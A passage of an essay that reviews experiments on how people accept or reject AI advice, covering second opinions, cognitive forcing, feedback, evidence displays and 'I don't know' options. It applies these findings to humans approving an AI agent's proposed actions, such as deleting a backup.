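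Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). On tasks such as guessing someone's weight from a photograph, people relied more on advice they thought came from an algorithm than on advice they thought came from other people. The preference was weaker when they chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among people with forecasting expertise.

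The two findings are compatible because Dietvorst and colleagues studied people who had seen the algorithm fail. An approver new to an agent might appreciate its proposals at first, then become averse to them after seeing its first mistake. Experts might resist from the start, as the people who thought they were good with money did.

Recent studies of AI advice also have mixed results. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people rejected most of the correct answers that contradicted their own. The bilingual speakers, however, usually relied on confidently worded answers to geography questions. Much of the difference may come from how little the bilingual speakers knew about the questions.

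How often people accept an AI system's right answer also depends on the task. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), people who started out wrong switched to the AI's right answer 59% of the time when predicting incomes, 42% when predicting whether someone would want a second date, and 36% when predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. They also switched to wrong answers 51%, 44% and 27% of the time, so the groups differed more in willingness to follow the AI than in ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

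### When a second opinion always appears

If people tend to favour their own view, a visible alternative might give them another reason to refuse. The best evidence comes from experiments on second opinions. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked 428 online workers whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw an AI model's answers, 15 of which were right. Three of the four groups also saw another worker's answer beside the model's. Nobody answered before seeing this advice, so the procedure is closer to approval than a standard judge-advisor experiment is.

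The second opinions made people less likely to accept the AI's wrong answers (overreliance) but more likely to reject its right ones (underreliance), with no significant change in the accuracy of their decisions. In the group whose second opinions agreed with the AI most often, people accepted about 12 percentage points fewer of its wrong answers and rejected about 6 points more of its right ones. Lu and colleagues note that the more accurate the AI is, the more likely this combination is to reduce people's accuracy. At these rates, it would do so if the AI were right more than about 66% of the time.

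For an agent that makes 50 bad proposals in 1,000, the same changes would lead approvers to reject about 6 more bad proposals and about 58 more good ones. That is worthwhile only if the harm from a bad proposal is roughly ten times the benefit of a good one.

In Lu and colleagues' statistical model, a typical participant with no second opinion followed the AI 87% of the time when it was right and 79% when it was wrong. Those rates fell to 67% and 55% when the participant saw disagreement from a worker in the group that agreed with the AI most often. Seeing disagreement made people stricter (the approval threshold, c, rose from about −1.0 to −0.3) but no better at telling when the AI was wrong (discrimination, d′, was about 0.3 in both cases).

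Many of the second opinions were not accurate enough to justify this influence. The published agreement rates can be used to calculate how accurate the other workers were and how likely the AI was to be right when they disagreed with it.

| How often the other workers agreed with the AI | Their own accuracy | Chance the AI was right when they disagreed | How often people followed the AI when it was right but the other worker disagreed |
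|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 72% | 57% | 67% |
| 50% | 52% | 73% | 72% |
| 30% | 42% | 74% | 73% |

The AI was right 75% of the time overall, and in the last two rows, disagreement was almost no evidence about whether it was right. Workers in the bottom row would have done better by guessing. Participants had no way of knowing this, and the rate at which they followed right answers still fell by about 15 points, from 87% with no second opinion.

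A second experiment, with 516 people, labeled the same second opinions as coming from either another worker or another AI model. The stated source made no significant difference. Underreliance rose in all four groups that saw second opinions, and two of them were significantly less accurate than people who saw the AI's answer alone.

Participants probably read very little. The median time for the whole first experiment was 176 seconds, or about nine seconds for each review of nearly 300 words. The results may therefore show how people use labels when they skim. If so, they are poor evidence about careful approvers but reasonable evidence about people clearing a long queue of permission prompts.

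### Second opinions on request

Lu and colleagues next ran an experiment with 336 participants that gave people a button for requesting the second opinion. Underreliance still rose among people who had the button, and overreliance did not fall significantly. Only 34% of one group and 39% of the other ever used the button.

The results look better for some of the people who requested second opinions. Lu and colleagues studied 31 people who had requested opinions from workers who usually agreed with the AI, and matched them to similar people who didn't have the option. Those who asked accepted 47% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 61% for their matches, and did not reject significantly more right ones. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69%, but that difference could be chance. The 44 people who requested opinions from workers who usually disagreed with the AI accepted fewer wrong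 answers but rejected more right ones.

This is weak support for putting rejected alternatives behind a button. The researchers matched people on characteristics such as age, education and performance on a short reasoning test, but people who ask for another opinion may be more doubtful of AI. In the group with the better result, people asked on 51% of the reviews the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right, so they hardly aimed their requests at its mistakes. A button would at least save time over always showing the alternatives, since decisions took no longer with second opinions on request than with none.

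### Advice from several AI systems

Tsuchiya and Baba compared advice from one, three and five AI systems. In their main study, 260 people in Japan each made 50 predictions about incomes, reoffending or dating. For each prediction, they gave an answer, read each system's prediction and explanation in turn, and answered again. The systems were simple statistical models that were each right on 35 of the 50 cases, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the explanations.

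People made more accurate decisions with three advisors than with one on two of the tasks. Accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on the dating task. The difference on the reoffending task was not significant. Five advisors were not significantly better than one on any task, but each group had only about 30 people, so this does not show that five are worse than three.

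More advisors should help if they make different mistakes. If each is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time with three advisors and 84% with five. These models had all learned from the same 500 cases, so they probably shared many errors. Several runs of one agent would share errors too.

Whether the advisors agreed affected people much more than how many there were. The next table covers panels of three whose majority contradicted the person's first answer.

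| Task | Switched to a right answer, all three agreed | Switched to a wrong answer, all three agreed | Switched to a right answer, two against one | Switched to a wrong answer, two against one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 79% | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 58% | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 68% | 37% | 35% |

People accepted both right and wrong answers much less often when one system dissented. They became more confident after unanimous advice and less confident after a split. With five advisors, a single dissenter made people switch answers less often on two of the tasks. When the panel split three to two, people were no more accurate than before they saw the advice.

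Some of this caution was sensible, because unanimous panels were more often right. The researchers also did not randomly assign disagreement to cases, and the systems presumably disagreed more on hard ones, where people might have hesitated anyway.

Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the effect of unanimity partly to conformity, which means going along with a group because it seems knowledgeable or because of pressure to fit in. Some participants said they felt they had to follow the majority. But average ratings of pressure were below 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, and only three of 18 correlations between switching and either felt pressure or the AI's perceived intelligence were significant. Most people could simply have been counting how many advisors gave each answer. Giving the advisors faces, names and a conversational tone did not significantly change accuracy or reliance.

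### When an alternative should raise doubt

An agent that proposes deleting a backup and lists compression as a rejected alternative is still recommending deletion. An approver in a hurry might nevertheless read the list as a sign of disagreement, as if it were a second opinion, and refuse a sound proposal. None of these experiments tested this directly, but people in the study by Lu and colleagues followed the AI less often even when the only sign of trouble was a second opinion no better than a guess.

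The presence of rejected alternatives is a reason to doubt a proposal if they appear more often with bad proposals than with good ones. Suppose that 95% of an agent's proposals are good and that it always lists two alternatives. The approver then learns nothing from their presence, and should remain 95% sure that the proposal is good unless the content of the alternatives gives a reason for doubt.

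Now suppose the agent lists an alternative only when it comes close to the proposal, which happens for 80% of bad proposals and 20% of good ones. A listed alternative lowers the odds that the proposal is good from 19:1 to 4.75:1, or 83%. If none is listed, the odds rise to 76:1, or about 99%. When an alternative appears, an approver should therefore refuse a deletion that needs 95% certainty but still approve compressing the logs, which needs only 50%.

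Approvers can't make this distinction unless they know the agent's rule for listing alternatives, and their instincts may mislead them. Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) argue in *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* that people undervalue conflicting independent opinions, yet gain confidence when sources that are not independent agree.

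## When approvers weigh proposals accurately

An approver who gave every proposal the right weight would do at least as well as the agent or the approver alone, whichever is better. In experiments, people with AI help usually fall short of this. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

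| People and AI together, compared with | Average difference (g) |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, when choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, when people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, when the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

These are averages of results that varied widely, so they don't show how often the combination did better. The pattern is the same with newer AI systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to review 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse by 0.35 than whichever was better, people alone or the AI alone.

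Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. In one of their examples, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. In another, which used pictures of birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

A simpler reason is that the weaker partner has less to contribute. When a person who is right 55% of the time disagrees with an AI that is right 73% of the time, the AI is more likely to be right unless the person has a particular reason to doubt it. Cases where the person is right and the AI is wrong can be rare. In Xu and colleagues' study, they made up only 8.9% of the questions, and combining people's judgements with the AI's raised the AI's accuracy by just 0.4 percentage points.

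People also override the AI when it is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where the AI was right 75% of the time, people overrode it in 30.5% of cases, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. If approvers rejected good and bad proposals at the same rates as these people overrode right and wrong advice, they would stop about 19 of 50 bad proposals and refuse about 263 of 950 good ones.

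In the 2024 analysis, showing explanations or confidence made no significant difference on average, so any benefit from a fuller display probably depends on the conditions in which people use it.

### Deciding before seeing the proposal

An approver who has already thought about a problem has something to compare the proposal with. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of prompting that thought, which they call cognitive forcing. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose one ingredient to replace in each, aiming to cut the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI was correct on 75% of the meals.

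Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and its reasons at once. Others had to choose an ingredient, wait 30 seconds or click a button before the suggestion appeared. The table shows what happened when the AI was wrong.

| When participants saw the suggestion | Chose the right ingredient | Followed the AI | Made another mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 49% | – | – |
| At once | 8% | 64% | 27% |
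| After choosing, waiting or clicking | 27% | 48% | 26% |

Forcing people to think reduced overreliance, but they still did much worse than people who never saw the AI's wrong suggestion. Accuracy across all the meals was nearly the same, at 57% with forcing and 56% without. Those totals imply that accuracy on meals the AI got right fell from about 72% to 67%.

By the earlier formulas, people became better at telling good proposals from bad ones (d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5) and stricter (c rose from about −0.5 to −0.2). With 50 bad proposals in 1,000, the same change would stop eight more bad ones but reject about 48 more good ones. That is worthwhile if a bad proposal does more than about six times as much harm as a good one does good, as when the bad proposal would delete a backup.

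The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment is stronger evidence for slowing people down than for having them decide first. A 30-second wait might be enough, although 100 waits would take an approver 50 minutes. People who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a developer who picked the most popular design could easily pick a bad one.

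Forcing may not help everyone. When Buçinca and colleagues scored the complete swap (which ingredient to remove and what to add), only people who enjoy demanding thought improved significantly. But both they and the other participants improved by about 20 points at choosing the ingredient to remove.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, people who assessed medical images gave the AI's estimate an average weight of 0.51, and moved towards it whether that made their own independent assessment better or worse. The AI's estimate influenced them more under time pressure.

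The calorie experiments by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel suggest that committing to an answer first can also make people discount good advice. An agent could instead ask for one fact the approver is likely to know. "Does anyone still need this backup?" takes less effort to answer than "How would you free some space?" and doesn't commit the approver to a rival plan. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested a similar question, about hidden assumptions, in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, but they asked it after people had seen the plan.

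### Learning from the agent's record

People can learn how far to trust an advisor if they find out each time whether it was right. In Li and Steyvers's study, participants learned to correct for an AI's overconfidence within 50 trials. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) likewise found that when people saw the right answers, their reliance on a language model came to match its accuracy within a few rounds. The paper also notes that such feedback may be rare in practice and can arrive late, as with financial or dietary advice.

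People may learn very little from experience without feedback. Participants in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) received repeated AI recommendations but never found out whether they were right, and showed no learning on average. Users of real systems are often in this position. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) found that most failures in a large set of conversations produced no visible sign. In one common pattern, the AI gave a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepted it.

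Suppose an approver wants to know whether 2% or 10% of an agent's proposals are bad. If the approver learns of every mistake, the chance of a clean record over 20 proposals is 67% at the lower rate and 12% at the higher one. A clean record is then fairly strong evidence for the lower rate, because it is 5.5 times as likely at that rate. If the approver learns of only one mistake in five, the chances are 92% and 67%, so a clean record is only 1.4 times as likely at the lower rate. The approver would need a clean record over about 105 proposals to have evidence as strong as 20 would give with full feedback.

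Refusals make this worse, because an approver who refuses to let an agent delete a backup usually doesn't learn whether anyone needed it. An approver who has become too suspicious of an agent will therefore get little evidence to correct that suspicion.

A visible failure prompts more careful checking, but perhaps only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when their previous task had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one successful task came between the failure and the defect. The numbers are small, but the pattern fits earlier research showing that people get worse at spotting a signal as it becomes rarer and the longer they watch for it. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises that research.

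A developer who displays the agent's record should include refused proposals and break the results down by type of action. An approver would learn more from "People later needed 2% of the backups this agent proposed to delete" than from months of approving deletions without hearing a complaint. None of these experiments tested such a display.

### Making the proposal cheap to check

Even an approver with good reason to doubt a proposal may not check it if checking takes too long. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice between the effort of checking and the risk of trusting. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time.

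Highlighting the AI's route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, because checking whether the line crossed a wall was much easier than solving the maze. It did not measurably reduce overreliance in small and medium mazes. Listing the same route in words ("left, up, right") did no better than giving no explanation. Offering 50 cents instead of one cent for each right answer also reduced overreliance.

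The most striking result came from a version that turned the line blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who used it saw about 45 wrong suggestions between them and accepted none. But software that can colour an illegal move can also reject the route without asking anyone. Approvers are most useful for catching mistakes that software can't detect, and a display can't mark those as clearly.

The same reasoning gives a limit on how long a check should take:

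longest worthwhile check = chance the proposal is bad × chance the check reveals it × loss avoided

If people still need 2% of the backups and a check would reveal 80% of those cases, avoiding a 19-hour loss justifies up to 18 minutes of checking. If compressing the logs has the same chance of going wrong but would waste only half an hour, it justifies at most 29 seconds of checking. An approver can finish the backup check well within 18 minutes if the agent shows when a program last read the backup and who created it. Just listing compression as an alternative doesn't make that check easier.

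Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, studied a decision much closer to approval. They gave 208 people eight claims to check and an AI system's verdict on each. One claim was about whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as was spent building it. Participants could use the verdict or choose to do more research, and could open two evidence documents on the same screen.

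Participants used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong, a d′ of about 1.0, which is higher than in most of the experiments on AI advice described so far. About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas few people clicked the links in earlier studies that only linked to sources.

Everyone in the study had access to the evidence, so it can't show how much the documents improved people's decisions. The AI was also wrong on half of the claims, and participants faced no penalty for choosing more research. People who saw no written explanation were more likely to open all the evidence (83%) than those who saw one (55–57%). The groups did not differ significantly in how they used the AI's verdicts, so the explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading without making decisions better or worse. Approvers might likewise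 read an agent's reasons for rejecting compression instead of checking the backup itself.

### What the approver knows and believes

Training in a subject does not guarantee that people will judge a proposal well, though expertise should help. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people whether tutors' comments to students were good examples of praise. The study's AI was right 80% of the time.

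Lay people were right 74.7% of the time and tutors 71.2%, averaged over all the displays. Readers can also use the published averages to estimate how often each group's answers matched the AI's, including when participants did not see the AI's answer.

| | Matched the AI when it was right | Matched the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tutors, AI's answer hidden | 75% | 52% |
| Tutors, AI's answer shown | 79% | 66% |
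| Lay people, AI's answer hidden | 78% | 54% |
| Lay people, AI's answer shown | 87% | 76% |

Tutors and lay people were equally good at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones (d′ was about 0.4 for both). Lay people were more willing to accept the AI's answer, and this helped them because the answer was usually right. Without AI, the tutors were no more accurate than lay people, so this experiment mainly shows the effect of thinking of oneself as an expert and provides little evidence about approvers who really do know more.

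Seeing the AI's answer also increased agreement more when the answer was wrong than when it was right. Most people already agreed with the right answers, so there was little room for improvement on those. The same would be true for an approver reviewing mostly sound proposals.

Approvers' beliefs about the AI matter too. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants estimated the answer, saw GPT-4's answer and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Its actual accuracy was 75%.

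After their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Half the participants also received research questions written by GPT-4, but these did not improve their accuracy (73%, versus 74% without them). Where GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts thought only 39% of its research questions were likely to help.

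Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. But some rise is reasonable. Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time, and research contradicts 30% of its wrong answers and none of its right ones. Someone who finds no contradiction should be 81% confident in the answer, even when it is wrong. Becoming much more confident than that after a weak search would be a mistake. Because everyone received the same description of GPT-4, the experiment also can't show how much their prior belief in it contributed to the rise.

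An approver who glances at the file names and finds no objection to deleting a backup should become only slightly more confident in the deletion, but much more confident after hearing from everyone who uses the server that they don't need the backup.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people who talked to a language model outperformed both the model and unaided people. On factual questions, participants who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model. This suggests that many of them answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. An approver could do the same by refusing the deletion if an auditor has asked for the backup and approving it otherwise. This makes good use of the approver's private knowledge, but it won't catch mistakes in the agent's work.

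### Support that suits the task

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the best display for one task can be a poor choice for another. In separate experiments, people worked out the missing picture in visual puzzles and answered logic questions from the LSAT. The AI was right 60% of the time on both tasks. One group saw its answer with an explanation, and another saw its answer with a probability for every option. The second display closely resembles showing an agent's confidence in each rejected alternative.

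| | Puzzles: agreed when the AI was right | Puzzles: corrected it when wrong | Logic: agreed when the AI was right | Logic: corrected it when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Probability for every option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

On the logic questions, people who saw explanations were right 72.5% of the time, more often than the AI alone. Those who saw probabilities were right 47.0% of the time, about the same as those who saw only the AI's answer (48.5%). On the visual puzzles, people who saw probabilities had the highest average accuracy, but accuracy did not differ significantly between displays. Each group had only 20 people, and different models supplied the answers for the two puzzle displays.

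The difference is probably because people can check a logical argument line by line, while a written account of a visual pattern is harder to compare with the picture. Probabilities show where to look, but they don't help people who can't solve the problem. Deciding whether to delete a backup is different because the approver usually lacks a fact about the server's users and may be able to get it by asking.

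In a smaller study, Cohen and colleagues had 27 people answer visual puzzles and rate their confidence from 1 to 5 before seeing the AI's answer. Each extra point of confidence cut the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. For example, if people who rated their confidence 1 switched 80% of the time, those who rated it 5 would switch about 31% of the time. Relying less on the AI when confident helps only if confident people are more often right. Seeing an explanation after the AI's answer raised participants' confidence but not their accuracy.

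Cohen and colleagues also tested a rule on their existing data. The rule accepted the AI's answer whenever the gap between its two highest probabilities was large enough, and otherwise kept the person's answer. Accuracy on the puzzles would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the people whose answers the rule used. Because this was calculated after the fact, a new test might show a smaller gain. The rule also doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do. If an agent assigns an 80% probability to deleting a backup being the right action and 15% to compressing the logs, the gap is wide, but 80% is still too low to justify deleting anything.

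### Room to say "I don't know"

An approver who can't judge a proposal should be able to say so, but AI advice can make people less willing to admit they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI system nearly always got wrong.

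In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of questions without AI and 3% when they could ask it for advice. In another, the AI's answer appeared whether or not people wanted it, and the share they declined fell from 35% to 1%. When the researchers measured confidence, it rose from about 30 to 76 with AI available, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

Financial incentives helped a little. In one experiment, people got a reminder before each question that they would gain 10 cents if right and lose 10 cents if wrong. Those with access to AI then declined to answer 8% of the questions instead of 2%, and they asked the AI for advice less often.

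Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that AI may change how sure people need to be before they answer. Their results could also mean that people kept the same standard but trusted the AI too much. With equal gains and losses, answering is worthwhile for anyone more than 50% sure, and people with AI thought they were well above that. The two explanations call for different remedies, since telling people to be more cautious won't help much if they already feel sure. For the film questions, the agent's record would have been more useful.

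The option to postpone a decision is very useful when someone can find the answer. Suppose an approver is 90% sure that a backup is redundant, and deleting it would save one hour if it is redundant but lose 19 hours if it isn't. Approving the deletion loses an hour on average (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 19), and refusing it gains nothing. If a colleague could settle the matter in six minutes, asking first would gain 0.8 hours on average. A prompt with only "approve" and "refuse" leaves out the best choice, so adding a "find out first" button might help more than showing two rejected alternatives.

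### When the server should show alternatives

Few proposals both risk a serious mistake and involve something the approver might know that the agent doesn't. Suppose 10 of every 100 proposals are deletions like the one in the server example, where showing the list saves a net 3.2 minutes each. The other 90 are routine commands where a better option would save only 30 minutes, so each list takes about 2.1 minutes more than it saves.

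| When the agent shows alternatives | Net minutes saved per 100 proposals |
|---|---|
| Always | −158 |
| On request, if approvers ask half the time regardless of the proposal | −79 |
| For all ten deletions | +32 |
| For the two deletions the agent is least sure of, if its confidence is informative | +57 |
| For the same two, if its confidence is uninformative | +6 |

Always showing alternatives could also worsen the approval fatigue that Anthropic's testers may have shown. A button that reveals alternatives on request is better only if approvers press it for the right proposals, and people who could request second opinions hardly requested them in the right cases. For routine commands, a button is still reasonable even if approvers rarely press it.

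The fourth row uses the discriminating agent from the earlier example, whose least confident fifth of deletions included 92% of the bad ones. Showing alternatives only for that fifth would be the best policy if the agent's confidence were reliable. If the developer thinks there is about an even chance of that, the policy is worth about the same on average as showing alternatives for every deletion. Until the developer has checked the agent's confidence against its past results, it is safer to show alternatives for all irreversible actions.

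This calculation is an inference from invented probabilities and one measured reading time. The evidence for each part of the resulting screen differs:

| Part of the screen | What experiments have tested | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| States what the deletion would do | Requests from an agent, by Hossain and colleagues | That the gain holds when bad proposals are rare |
| Asks whether anyone needs the backup before recommending deletion | Choosing or waiting before seeing advice about meals, by Buçinca and colleagues | That a narrower question works, and works for approvals |
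| Lists compression as an alternative | Several data analyses shown side by side, in *Agentic Path Maps* | That the list helps people stop bad deletions |
| Uses the agent's confidence to decide when to list it | A rule applied afterwards to visual puzzles, by Cohen and colleagues | That an agent's stated confidence is good enough |
| Offers "find out first" | "Do more research" in fact-checking, by Warren and colleagues | That approvers would choose it when it is worth the time |

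The agent could also show its alternatives after a refusal. At that point the list can't lead anyone to refuse a sound deletion, and it adds no reading time to the proposals that people approve. The approver would also see what the agent is likely to try next. No experiment has tested this, but it is one of the uses of the list that would take the least reading time, because users seldom refuse individual requests.
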